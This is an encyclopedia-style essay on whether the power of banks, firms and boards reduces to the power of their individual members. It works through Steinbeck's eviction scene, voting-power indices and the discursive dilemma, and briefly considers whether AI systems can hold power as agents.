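# Whether Organizational Power Reduces to the Power of Individual Members

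## What it means for an organization to hold power

Organizational power is the power that people ascribe to firms, government agencies and other organized groups when they say that a company closed a plant or that an agency refused a permit. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what such statements describe. Some read them as shorthand for what executives, shareholders or officials did. Others read them literally, as statements about the organization itself. Still others think that part of the power belongs to nobody. The dispute spans political theory, sociology and social ontology (the philosophical study of what groups and institutions are). It also bears on artificial intelligence, since AI systems now make organizational decisions that only people used to make.

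A scene in John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939) illustrates the problem. A tractor driver tells a tenant farmer that he will plough through the farmer's dooryard after dinner, whether or not the house is still there. The tenant says he will be in the window with a rifle. The driver answers that this would be killing the wrong man, because the tenant would hang and somebody else would take over the tractor. The driver's orders came from the bank, so the tenant proposes to go after its president and board of directors. But the driver has heard that the bank gets its own orders from the East, to make the land show a profit or close. When the tenant asks whom he can shoot, the driver says there may be nobody, and that maybe "the thing isn't men at all". The political theorists Hayward and Lukes took the title of *Nobody to Shoot?* (2012) from this exchange.

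Earlier in the same chapter, the landowners' spokesmen argue with the tenants about what a bank is. The tenants object that a bank is only made of men. The spokesmen reply that it is something more, because a bank goes on doing things that all the men in it detest. Some of the men who talk this way are also declining responsibility for the eviction, so Steinbeck does not present them as neutral witnesses, but they could be self-serving and still be right. Somebody or something had the power to put the families off the land. The question is who or what was the holder of that power, where the "holder" is the entity to which a power is correctly ascribed.

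### Having power, using it and profiting from it

The literature uses "power" in two main senses. Power-to is an agent's capacity to bring about an outcome, such as a harvest. Power-over is one agent's capacity to affect what another does or can do. The bank has this kind of power over its tenants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some theorists treat these as separate concepts, while others, including Steven Lukes, count power-over as one kind of power-to. On the definitions used here, Lukes is right, because a change in what another agent does or can do is an outcome.

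Max Weber gave the classic definition of power-over. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he defined power as the probability that "one actor within a social relationship" can carry out "his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. The eviction mostly fits this definition, since the tenants resisted and lost. But if everyone in the bank really hated what it was doing, it is hard to name the person whose will prevailed. Weber found the concept very broad, since almost any quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to impose his will, and he preferred the narrower idea of a command that a given group will probably obey. He also shifts between different holders of power. When he discusses a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel, he attributes that power to the bank, but a sentence later he says the bank's management gives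 the orders.

Theorists disagree about whether power requires intention. The sociologist Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, starts from Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to produce intended effects, and notes that Dennis Wrong later made it "intended and foreseen" to exclude lucky accidents. Lukes, in his exchange with Clarissa Hayward, also counts effects that the powerful neither intend nor act to produce, arguing that we often hold agents responsible for those too. If power requires intention, a bank can hold power only if it can intend something, and that requires a theory of group agents (organized groups that can themselves represent the world, set goals and act). An organization has one less condition to meet if power does not require intention.

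Having power also differs from exercising it. Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. His definition started a long debate in which most parties treated power as something one sees in use. Lukes shared that view in 1974, but by 2005 he had given it up and wrote that power is a capacity that may never be exercised. His later view is better, as the tenants' history illustrates. The family had borrowed in bad years until the bank owned the land, and then stayed on and kept a share of what they raised. During all that time the bank had the power to evict them but did not use it.

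Benefiting from a decision is also different from having power over it. The driver gains from the eviction, and he expects a couple of dollars extra if he caves in a house, but he has no say in whether the families go. Domhoff treats benefit as one indicator from which researchers can infer power, with more or less confidence. His other indicators are who holds important positions, who wins disputes and who has a reputation for being powerful. He cites a study of Western democracies in which incomes were more equal where voters had elected more social democrats since 1945, which is some evidence that inferring power from benefit is sound on average. But an unequal distribution can also arise without anyone planning it, and powerful people sometimes choose to pass benefits down to others. Holding an important position can mislead too, because some people at the top have little power beyond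 their formal authority. So if a bank's shareholders grew richer from an eviction, that does not establish that they were the ones with the power to evict.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The bank is only made of men" sounds as if it settled the matter. It can express at least three different claims.

The plainest reason to think that an organization's power reduces to its members' power is that organizations consist only of people. Philosophers call the more careful version of this claim ontological individualism, the view that facts about individuals and their relations fix all social facts. *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (Epstein 2009) describes it as almost universally accepted, but argues that it is false unless it is weakened until it amounts to physicalism, the view that physical facts fix everything. *Rescuing Ontological Individualism* (Guala) defends it. Most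 people who believe in the reality of social wholes also accept something like it. *Generativity and emergence* (Little 2020) contrasts John Stuart Mill with the sociologist Émile Durkheim, whom it presents as the founding opponent of individualist social science. Durkheim granted that society contains only individuals, just as a living cell contains only mineral particles. He denied only that the properties of the whole can be reduced to those of the parts.

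A second claim, methodological individualism, is that social scientists must explain social facts by the actions and attitudes of individuals. In Lukes, Bulle and Di Iorio's *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*, Lukes distinguishes a strict version, which bans talk of institutions from explanations, from a milder one, which requires only that any causal claim about society come with an account of the mechanism among individuals. Someone could fully meet the milder requirement, tracing each instruction from the East to the bank and from the bank to the driver, and still conclude that the bank held the power. Conversely, someone who thinks that only people have power may still explain events by what "the bank" did, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* points out, explanations at that level can be easier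 to establish and to teach.

The claim at issue is that an organization's power is nothing but the power of its members. An account of power is reductive if, on that account, every true statement about an organization's power can be restated as a statement about its members' power. It is non-reductive if some of these statements cannot be restated this way. Ontological individualism does not entail the reductive account, though many people who assert that account seem to think it does. Explaining why it does not requires two technical terms.

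### Supervenience, reduction and the gap between them

One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second differs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism gives the example of a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club unless some of the people involved change their beliefs or their relations to one another.

Here, a fact about a group reduces to facts about its members if it can be restated in terms of them without loss. For example, a school class's average mark reduces to the pupils' marks. "The class averaged 60" means that the pupils' marks, added up and divided by the number of pupils, come to 60, so someone who knows every mark has nothing more to learn about the average.

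According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), everyone agrees that reduction requires supervenience. But supervenience is not enough for reduction if reduction also requires identity or entailment. For any two properties P and Q, nothing can change with respect to the combined property P & Q without changing with respect to P or Q, so {P & Q} supervenes on {P, Q}. Yet neither P nor Q on its own entails P & Q. Similarly, if a vault has two locks and two officers hold one key each, facts about the officers determine whether the pair can open the vault, but neither officer has the power to open it alone.

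A defender of the reductive account can rightly reply that the restatement need not take the officers one at a time. "She can turn her key, he can turn his, and each will do so if the other does" fully accounts for their power to open the vault. Logic also supports this reply. If the supervenience is a matter of logic and not merely of natural law, and we may freely combine the underlying properties with "and", "or", "not" and "every", then each supervening property is entailed by some such combination. So the vault example refutes only a crude version of the reductive account, on which every power of the group must be a power of some one member.

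The more serious gap is that ontological individualism allows any facts about any individuals to determine an organization's power, whereas the reductive account needs facts about the *power* of the organization's *members*. When the tenants talk of getting their guns, the owners' men tell them that the sheriff will come first and then the troops. Neither the sheriff nor the soldiers belong to the bank, but its power to evict depends on their readiness to act, and on a general acceptance that a paper with numbers on it makes somebody an owner. These are all facts about people, so they are consistent with ontological individualism, but they are not facts about what the bank's own people can do, as the reductive account requires.

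The bank's president can call on the sheriff to clear the land only as president of the bank. A reductive account might count this as a member's power, but it is doubtful that a restatement mentioning his position eliminates reference to the bank. Maurice Mandelbaum raised a similar difficulty in 1955 with the example of a bank teller. Defining a teller requires mentioning a bank, defining a bank requires mentioning legal tender and contracts, and defining these requires further social concepts. Later writers added that indefinitely many arrangements of people can amount to a church or a bureaucracy, so a translation into statements about individuals would be an open-ended list.

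These grounds are not enough to reject the reductive account. Few opponents of methodological individualism have followed Mandelbaum in relying on the claim that statements about institutions cannot be translated into statements about individuals, and a reductionist may accept that describing an organization's power takes a long list of facts about individuals. But reductionists still need an argument for their account, because the fact that banks are made up of people does not establish it.

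### Three answers to the tenant

On the reductive view, only individual people hold power, and "the bank evicted the tenants" summarizes what directors, managers and drivers did or could have done. The tenants come close to this view when they insist that the bank consists only of men.

On the non-reductive view, some organizations hold power that cannot be fully described in terms of their members' power, so the bank may hold power that none of its people holds. This is the defensible part of the owners' spokesmen's claim that men made the bank but cannot control it.

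On the remaining view, some power is structural, meaning it works through social arrangements rather than anyone's deliberate act, and such power has no holder. The driver comes close to this view when he suggests that there may be nobody to shoot.

One can accept both that organizations hold power and that some power has no holder. The reductive view rules out organizations as holders, and its defenders usually describe supposed cases of power without a holder as something other than power.

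### What depends on the answer

Lukes, borrowing from the philosopher Peter Morriss, says people want a concept of power so that they can find out what they and others can bring about, decide whom to hold responsible, and judge whole societies by how much freedom they leave their members. Different answers to the tenant's question give different results for each of these purposes.

The question matters most obviously for blame. If the reductive view is correct, blaming a bank is a way of blaming people in it, and if none of them could have acted otherwise, no one can be blamed. If banks hold power themselves, a bank may remain answerable after every officer involved has retired. Power and blame do not match perfectly, however. Hayward and Lukes agree that there is also a political responsibility for outcomes to which many people contribute without any of them being at fault, and Lukes notes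 that an official can be legally responsible for an event, such as a bankruptcy, that he did nothing to cause.

How legislators regulate a company depends partly on who they think holds its power. A legislator who thinks the directors hold it has reason to make them personally liable. One who thinks the company itself holds it will look to licences, limits on size or forced break-up, which bind the company whoever runs it. If competition for profit would drive any bank in the same position to carry out the same eviction, neither approach will do much, and the rules under which all banks lend need changing. Steinbeck's tenant points out that this kind of trouble can be changed because men made it, unlike lightning or earthquakes.

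Describing what an AI system does also involves choosing whom to name as the holder of power. Suppose a lender's AI system turns down a loan application that no employee ever looks at. One could say that the system, the lender, or the executives who installed the system refused the loan.

The word "individual" can mean a human being or a single agent of any kind. For most of the history of the debate, the difference did not matter. Weber's definition refers to an "actor", while another of his formulations, quoted by Domhoff, refers to "a man or a number of men", and readers have had little reason to choose between them. In *Group Agency*, Shussett (2024) observes that if agency requires the ability to form an intention and act on it, then anything with that ability is an agent, perhaps including an animal or a computer. He adds that nearly all work on group agency nevertheless assumes groups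 of humans. The claim that "only individuals hold power" excludes banks under either meaning of "individual", but under the second it allows an AI system to hold power, provided that the system is an agent. Under the second meaning, a company in which AI systems made all the decisions could therefore have no power beyond that of the individuals in it, even though hardly any of that power belonged to people.

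## The case that only individual people hold power

Max Weber is the usual starting point for the view that only people hold power, although his main concern was how sociologists should explain events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, he accepted speaking of states, associations and business corporations as if they were persons who make plans and suffer losses, but he wanted sociologists to treat them as "solely the resultants and modes of organization of the particular acts of individual persons". He wanted this because, in his view, only individual persons act in a way that others can understand from the inside.

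Weber counted behaviour as action only if the person attaches a meaning to it. A man chopping wood may be earning a wage, storing fuel for himself or working off anger, and an observer who learns which it is has explained the chopping. To understand a rise in evictions, a sociologist has to study the motives of the people who order them, because the rise itself has no motive. Weber thought machines, too, could be understood only through the purposes of the people who make and use them.

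This argument is about explanation, but it becomes an argument about power when combined with Weber's definition of power, which refers to an actor's own will. If only individual people have wills, then only individual people have power. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise about wills, which Weber assumes more than he defends. Anyone who thinks a well-organized firm can have its own aims will reject that premise.

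Karl Popper and his former student J.W.N. Watkins made the doctrine stricter. Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, quotes Popper's demand that we understand all social phenomena "as resulting from the decisions, actions, attitudes, etc., of human individuals". Watkins allowed "half-way" explanations, such as tracing inflation to full employment. But he thought an explanation reaches "rock bottom" only when we deduce the event from statements about individuals' dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations to one another. He also held that either human beings are the only moving agents in history or superhuman agents are at work in it. These two options leave out other possible agents, such as a bank that could form intentions, which would be neither human nor superhuman in any worrying sense.

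Popper also dropped Weber's reason for preferring explanations in terms of individuals. He held that the social and natural sciences both give causal explanations, make predictions and test them, and that understanding has no special role in either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this makes it hard to say why explanations in terms of individuals should be better than others, especially if a half-way explanation tells us what we need to know.

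Individualists are more persuasive when they show how much can happen without a collective agent. Friedrich Hayek's example was a path through a wood. The first walker takes the easiest route and tramples it slightly, which makes it a little easier for the next walker, and eventually a path forms that nobody planned. In the 1980s Jon Elster and other social scientists added an argument from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Members of a social class can be in the same position, because they may all want a change while each would rather leave the effort to the others. People who share an interest may therefore fail to act on it together, so it would be a mistake to credit a group with power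 merely because its members want the same thing.

### Groups as people with resources

Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, analysed power in individualist terms. Roughly, a person has power over an issue if she would get one outcome if she wanted it and the opposite outcome if she wanted that instead. A group has power over an issue if its members would get whichever outcome they all wanted. A member who could achieve nothing alone can still have some power over the issue by belonging to such a group. The analysis does not require the group to have any wants apart from those of its members.

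But this is too generous on its own. The depositors of a bank could ruin it by all withdrawing their money on the same morning, so they have collective power over whether it survives. Yet few people would say they are as powerful as the board. The difference is that the directors meet every month, while most depositors have never met, and each would need some assurance about what the others will do.

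The political scientist Keith Dowding centred his theory on this difference. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out his view in order to criticize it. Dowding defines outcome power as an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about, and social power as the ability to do this by deliberately changing other actors' incentives. These correspond closely to power-to and power-over. He attributes both to agents and denies that structures have any power. To find out how powerful a group is, he looks at its members' resources and then at how badly it suffers from the collective action problem, the difficulty of getting people to contribute to something that would benefit them all. In a later reply to commentators, Dowding again argues that powerlessness depends on collective action problems.

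This suggests that a firm is a set of people who have largely solved their collective action problem. Wages, promotions and the threat of dismissal give each employee a reason to do her part. The firm can therefore do things that the same number of strangers could not, and we can explain why without treating the firm itself as a holder of power. Economists who describe the firm as a nexus of contracts, a bundle of agreements among people, hold a similar view.

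Lukes and Haglund object that powerful people often cause the collective action problems of the weak. Employers in the United States can make it difficult to form a union, because labour law protects workers poorly and the penalties for breaking it are mild. President Reagan broke the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s. In the American South, racist attitudes kept striking white miners from joining with black ones. These examples are good reasons to look beyond the characteristics of the powerless group, where Dowding tends to stop, but they are compatible with individualism, since one can trace the workers' weakness to the power of other people. However, Lukes and Haglund sometimes say that "companies" create the obstacles, and the dispute is over whether that is shorthand for managers.

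Lukes and Haglund also object to Dowding's account of luck. Politicians often avoid policies that would hurt business even when no business owner has asked them to. Dowding calls capitalists who benefit in this way "systematically lucky", since they get what they want without having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians simply by carrying on business as usual, and that how much power they have varies with political choices, as Scandinavia's more equal incomes suggest. An individualist who wants to count this as power needs an account in which people can have power without deliberately using it.

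### Power with other people's help

A chief executive who closes a plant relies on other people to lock the gates, write the redundancy notices and stop the payroll. If power were only what a person could do alone, she would have very little, and the company would be an obvious candidate to hold the rest.

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) defines social power in a way that avoids this result. An agent's social power is her capacity, within a given social structure, to bring about certain outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, though either group may be empty. Abizadeh thinks theorists since Weber have noticed the resistance but overlooked the assistance. He distinguishes three ways of having power with others. People may act on a joint intention, adjust strategically to what they expect each other to do, or act in ways that combine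 without any such calculation.

The executive's case fits the definition well. The structure includes company law and her contract, and the outcome is the plant's closure. Managers, lawyers and payroll clerks assist, and a union may resist. "The company closed the plant" then means that she closed it with the staff's help.

Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, accepts the part about assistance but objects that Abizadeh's definition makes all power of agents social. If nobody needs to assist or resist, a hermit's power to chop wood seems to count as social. Kolodny replaces "despite the resistance of" certain agents with "thereby affecting" them. His version handles the closure better because the executive's decision affects all the workers, including those who resisted nobody because they accepted their redundancy pay or had not yet heard the news.

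Both definitions leave it unclear who is helping whom. If the executive can close the plant with the payroll clerk's help, perhaps the clerk can close it with the executive's help. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the outcome would come about if the agent were to favour it. The plant would close if the executive came to favour closing it, but not if only the clerk did. The same test shows where the executive's power ends. If she came to favour giving the company's cash to her brother, the finance director and the board would presumably stop her.

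The same paper extends the idea to people who do not act. Abizadeh imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims so well that they kill a threatening police officer without telling him. The godfather did nothing, but what happened depended on what he would have wanted, so Abizadeh counts this as a passive kind of power, which he calls elicitory. He says the same of a capitalist who controls a giant corporation and would move it abroad if taxes rose, so the government keeps taxes low without being asked. Dowding would call this man lucky, but Abizadeh's description is more convincing, because the tax rate depends on what the capitalist wants. It also fits ordinary offices, where managers often cancel a project because they know the chief executive would dislike it.

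Abizadeh also has an answer to Steinbeck's spokesmen, who said that every man in the bank hates what the bank does. He describes a senior civil servant who cares only about following the correct procedure and affects many lives by doing so. She exercises power over those effects, even ones she regrets, provided that she favours the combination of acting as she does and having her actions take effect. A bank officer who dislikes evictions but wants to do his job well meets this condition. But an officer who signs an eviction order to keep his salary, and privately hopes the sheriff will lose the order, does not seem to. If everyone in the bank were like him, the families would still have to leave, and it would be hard to say which person's power had removed them.

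Help also comes in degrees. In another of Abizadeh's cases, three small assassins push a car over a cliff with a victim in the trunk, though any two of them could have done it. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but each was a necessary part of a pair of pushes that would have been sufficient, which is enough to make it a partial cause. Dahl's definition of power leaves out such contributions because it counts only what would not otherwise have happened. Voting theorists have developed ways to measure this kind of shared power.

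### Three shareholders

Suppose a company has three shareholders. A holds 50 votes, B holds 49 and C holds 1, and a proposal passes if it gets at least 51. A coalition is a set of shareholders who vote yes. The shareholders can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one, and three of the eight win.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Shareholders whose departure would make it lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
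| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

The other five lose. A alone has only 50 votes, and so do B and C together.

The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by counting her swings, which are the cases where her departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. A has three swings, and B and C have one each. Dividing by the total of five gives normalized Banzhaf shares of 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

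The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often each shareholder is pivotal, meaning the one who brings a coalition up to the required 51 votes, when the shareholders join one at a time in every possible order. There are six orders. B is pivotal in the order A, B, C, C is pivotal in the order A, C, B, and A is pivotal in the other four. The index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

The indices differ on how far A is ahead, but both give B, with 49 votes, no more power than C, with one. Either B or C can give A enough votes to pass a motion, and the two together cannot pass anything without A. Anyone who used the share register to measure each person's power would therefore greatly overestimate B's.

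The sociologist James Coleman thought that the Shapley-Shubik index suited the wrong kind of situation. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, explains that the index comes from a theory of how players divide a fixed prize. Coleman accepted that this sometimes happens, for instance when the delegations that backed a winning candidate share out the offices. But most collective decisions are about whether to do something, such as pass a law, and the members do not bargain over its consequences for each of them. A vote on closing a plant is usually like this, so the Banzhaf count is the better guide to it.

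That count also has a gap. When all three shareholders vote yes, only A is critical, so B's vote earns no credit. Yet B's vote was a necessary part of a smaller coalition, A and B, that would also have won, just as each assassin's push was part of a sufficient pair. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) proposes an index that gives partial credit in such cases and proves that it meets several standard requirements for a measure of voting power. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, in The Journal of Politics, uses Abizadeh's measure to explain how members of a permanent minority can have less power than others although every vote has the same formal weight. The measure suits individualists because it finds power in contributions that the older indices miss.

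### When the rule changes and the people do not

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, also proposed a measure of the shareholders' power as a body. A body with n members and w winning coalitions has a power to act of w/2ⁿ, which is the fraction of all possible coalitions that win. For the three shareholders, it is 3/8. If the company's constitution required unanimity, only one coalition would win and the body's power to act would fall to 1/8.

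Coleman measured a member's power to prevent action as her number of swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, and her power to initiate action as her number of swings divided by the number of losing coalitions. The table gives the results for four rules that the same three people might adopt.

| Rule | Company's power to act | A's power to prevent, to initiate | B's and C's power, each, to prevent, to initiate |
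|---|---|---|---|
| Any one shareholder may act | 7/8 | 1/7, 1 | 1/7, 1 |
| Any two shareholders may act | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 51 of the 100 votes | 3/8 | 1, 3/5 | 1/3, 1/5 |
| All three must agree | 1/8 | 1, 1/7 | 1, 1/7 |

Under the 51-vote rule, A can block everything but cannot pass anything alone. The United States is in a similar position in the International Monetary Fund, where it can veto certain important decisions. Requiring unanimity would give B and C a full veto and make it harder for everyone to get anything done.

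Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council's voting rules had nearly immobilized it from the start, and that enlarging the council made matters worse. The original council had eleven members and needed seven votes to act, including those of all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a vote against, only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes, or 2.8 percent, would pass a measure. The enlarged council has fifteen members and needs nine votes, still including those of all five permanent members, so 848 of 32,768 combinations would pass, or 2.6 percent. Any permanent member can block action alone, while the council as a whole has very little power to act.

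These figures assume that every combination of votes is equally likely. Leech stresses that this assumption is meant for studying the rule, not for predicting how people will vote. If A, B and C always agreed, their company would act just as easily under unanimity as under any other rule. Coleman's number also measures only how readily a body can reach a decision, not what the company can do afterwards with its money and lawyers.

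Even so, the example raises a problem for individualists. With the same three members holding the same shares, the company's power to act is 3/8 under one rule and 1/8 under another. If that power were simply the members' own, it would be strange for it to fall by two thirds when only the rule has changed.

One reply is that the shareholders' own powers have changed as well, as the table shows. Leech's formulas imply something stronger. The company's power to act equals any shareholder's power to initiate action divided by the sum of her powers to initiate and to prevent it, provided she has at least one swing. For A this is 3/5 divided by 8/5, and for B it is 1/5 divided by 8/15, and both come to 3/8. So the company's power to act contains no information beyond the powers of a single such shareholder, which looks like a reduction in the strict sense, as with the class average.

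This argument is less decisive than it looks. A shareholder's power to prevent action is defined as her chance of being critical *given that the company acts*, so the company's number is already built into hers. The arithmetic shows that the two kinds of power are linked, but it supports reducing the shareholder's power to the company's as well as it supports the reverse.

A better reply is that rules do nothing unless people follow them. A unanimity rule exists because shareholders, company secretaries, registrars and judges treat a proposal with two supporters as having failed. When the rule changes, what these people are prepared to do also changes, so the description "same people, different rule" is misleading. Abizadeh takes this view of social structures in general, describing them as relations that people stabilize by acting on shared expectations, rules and practices. A company's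 constitution has force only because living people still accept it, even if the founders who wrote it are long dead.

Many of the people whose acceptance matters are not members of the company, just as the sheriff did not belong to Steinbeck's bank. The reduction can survive this, because a power can depend on people who do not hold it. Abizadeh observes that in society even someone's power to lift a boulder depends on others not being disposed to stop her, perhaps because they respect her property. Nobody concludes that those others share her power. Similarly, the shareholders' power can depend on a judge's readiness to recognize their vote without the judge sharing that power. This seems right, and it means that the change of rule does not by itself show that the company has power of its own. The reduction needs a separate answer to the difficulty that arises when a group votes on several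 linked questions and its majorities contradict one another.

In work from 1973 that Leech describes, Coleman treated firms, unions and churches as "corporate actors" that vote in a wider society alongside individuals. A person's power through an organization is then her power inside it multiplied by the organization's power outside it. Suppose the shareholders' company belongs to a trade association and has a 1/2 probability of being critical there. Within the company, A is critical with probability 3/4, and B and C with probability 1/4 each, if the other two vote at random. Their powers through the company are then 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. These add up to 5/8, which is more than the company's 1/2, so a company's power is not the sum of its members' powers through it. An individualist can still use the formula, but has to treat the company's vote as shorthand for a joint act of the people behind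 it.

### Institutions inside the description of people

All these replies describe people as shareholders, judges and executives. Lukes argued in 1968 that such descriptions already contain the institutions the individualist wants to do without. He arranged facts about individuals on a scale that starts with genes and brain states. The second group, which includes aggression and gratification, involves consciousness but no social group. The third, which includes co-operation, power and esteem, needs a social setting but no particular institution. The last includes cashing a cheque, saluting and voting, which make sense only where there are banks, armies and elections.

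Lukes then asked which of these facts an individualist may use in an explanation. If she uses only facts from the first three groups, she has to reject most of the explanations that sociologists and everyone else rely on, and nobody has shown how to replace them. No theory of brain states explains a shareholder meeting, for example. If she also uses facts from the last group, she can explain a great deal, but Lukes thought she gained nothing, because Mandelbaum's bank teller still presupposes a bank, which has "merely been swept under the carpet". Lukes saw no reason to require that we talk about the teller and not the bank.

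The objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to define organizations entirely in terms of individuals, because "B can cast 49 votes" is a fact about B only because there is a company in which B holds shares. Lukes also answers the philosopher Ian Jarvie, who had written that "army" is merely the plural of "soldier". Lukes says that statements about armies are true because of what is true of soldiers, but that they do not mean the same thing as statements about soldiers, and that nobody could be a soldier if there were no armies.

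Weber's own position is easier to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from atomism, the attempt to describe people as they would be without any society and then deduce what happens when they meet. Thomas Hobbes took that approach when he asked readers to imagine men who had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms. Weber required only that explanations be given in terms of what people think and intend. He could accept that many of those thoughts are about banks, armies and votes.

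More importantly, Lukes was attacking a claim about explanation, whereas the claim here is about who holds power. Mentioning an institution is different from saying that it has power. "She can cross the border" makes no sense unless there is a border, but the ability it describes is hers alone. Likewise, "B can block the sale if C also votes no" presupposes a company but attributes power only to B and C. So an individualist can concede that shareholders can't be described without referring to companies, and still hold that every power described belongs to a person.

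## The case that organizations hold power of their own

Defenders of the non-reductive view reject Weber's premise that only people have wills. They argue that some companies, agencies and parties have goals and beliefs of their own and act on them, so a company can carry out its will as literally as a director can carry out hers. They have to show that these goals and beliefs belong to the company and not just to its directors.

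In 1979 the philosopher Peter French made the first developed argument that corporations can have intentions of their own. He held that someone is accountable for an event only if she caused it by doing something she intended, so a corporation can be accountable only if it can intend things. Its intentions, he argued, come from its "corporate internal decision structure", which consists of a chart of positions showing who answers to whom and a set of rules for recognizing a decision as the company's. Suppose a manager shuts a plant because she dislikes the town. Under most companies' rules, that is not a company decision. But if the directors vote for closure at a properly called meeting, on grounds that fit the company's policies, then the company has closed the plant for a reason, even though each director may have voted for a different, personal reason, such as pleasing the chairman.

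Critics objected that formal decision structures often differ from how firms really decide. French could answer by describing the rules people in the firm actually follow. A harder objection comes from a reductionist who accepts both the organization chart and the rules, but says they merely label certain acts of directors as the company's. The rules of football turn a striker's kick into a goal for the team, but nobody infers that the team has a mind. French needs a case in which the company's view differs from the views of the people who run it.

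### What makes a group an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit describe such cases in *Group Agency* (2011), the book that most of the later debate is about. They define an agent as a system that has representational states (beliefs about its surroundings) and motivational states (goals for what its surroundings should be like), and that can act on its surroundings to achieve those goals. Their critic Lars Moen adopts this definition in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023).

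A simple robot could satisfy this definition. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, imagines one that scans a table for bottles and cups lying on their sides and stands them up. He counts it as an agent because it adjusts to the size, shape and position of each object. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it isn't an agent because it adjusts to too little variation. The definition requires neither consciousness nor a brain, and List later applied it to AI systems.

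Some groups of people fail the test even while they are acting together. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and a plan, but we can only guess what those particular people would have thought to do if they had had a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has procedures for deciding how to respond when demand falls or the law changes, and it would still have them if half its staff left.

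List and Pettit also require an agent to be rational to some degree. Its beliefs must usually fit the facts, its attitudes must fit one another, and its actions must fit its attitudes. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system is an agent if we can best predict its behaviour by treating it as one. A person playing chess against a computer can best predict its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, because tracing its circuits would take too long. List and Pettit think the same is true of some groups. A supplier who considers what a company wants and believes will often predict its next order better than one who studies each employee.

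An agent in this sense has power-to, because by definition it can change its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Even the robot has the power to stand a bottle up. A company that is an agent therefore has power-to, and if it can close the only plant in a town, it also has power-over. Some philosophers doubt that an organization can cause anything its members have not already caused, but that is a separate objection.

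This step alone does not refute the reductive account, because some firms have a founder who decides everything. When such a firm "wants" to close a plant, that just means the founder wants to close it. To refute the account, List and Pettit need an organization whose judgements differ from its members' judgements, and they find one by looking at votes on connected questions.

### A board whose majorities contradict each other

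Suppose a company's policy is to close a plant if it is dangerous (p) and cannot be repaired affordably (q), and otherwise to keep it open. All three directors accept the policy, but they disagree about the facts.

| | Dangerous (p) | Cannot be repaired affordably (q) | Close the plant (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
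| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors' majority views are inconsistent, even though each director's own views are consistent. Most directors think that the plant is dangerous, and most think that it cannot be repaired affordably, but most reject the closure that follows from these two findings. Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma.

The board can take only four complete and consistent positions. It can accept both findings and close the plant, accept only the finding about danger, accept only the finding about cost, or accept neither. Each requires the board to adopt at least one judgement that two of its three members reject.

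List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No procedure can accept every possible combination of consistent votes, always deliver a complete and consistent result, give every member's votes equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule using only the votes on that question. A board therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. It could require larger majorities, since with k questions a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. With three questions, the majority must exceed two thirds, so a board of three must be unanimous. Under that rule, the directors in the example would reach no view on the danger, the cost or the closure.

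List and Pettit prefer to give up the requirement that the votes on a question settle that question. Under a premise-based procedure, the board votes on the danger and the cost and accepts what follows from the results, so the plant closes. Under a conclusion-based procedure, it votes directly on closure and the plant stays open, but the board must then drop one of its findings, and the vote on closure does not determine which. A board could also choose the consistent position that conflicts with the fewest individual votes, but here three positions tie. Accepting all three propositions, accepting only the danger, and accepting only the cost each conflict with four of the nine votes, while rejecting all three propositions conflicts with five.

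Real boards often decide such questions months apart, which makes the difficulty harder to avoid. Suppose the directors find in January that the plant is dangerous and tell the safety regulator. In March they find that repairs are unaffordable and tell the company's lenders. In June, two of the three directors oppose closing the plant. If the board follows that majority, the company will be running a plant that it has told outsiders is dangerous and that it can't afford to repair. The board could withdraw one of the findings, but two directors still believe each of them. Pettit counts the ability to make and honour commitments as part of group agency, and a board that follows the majority on every question cannot reliably do this.

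A company can even adopt a judgement that none of its members holds. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen, 2019) discusses a group that divides questions between two sets of experts. In the plant's case, engineers might decide whether it is dangerous and accountants whether the company can afford to repair it. Suppose the engineers all find the plant dangerous but privately think repairs would be cheap, while the accountants all find repairs unaffordable but privately think the plant is safe. Everyone then opposes closure, but the company's policy requires it.

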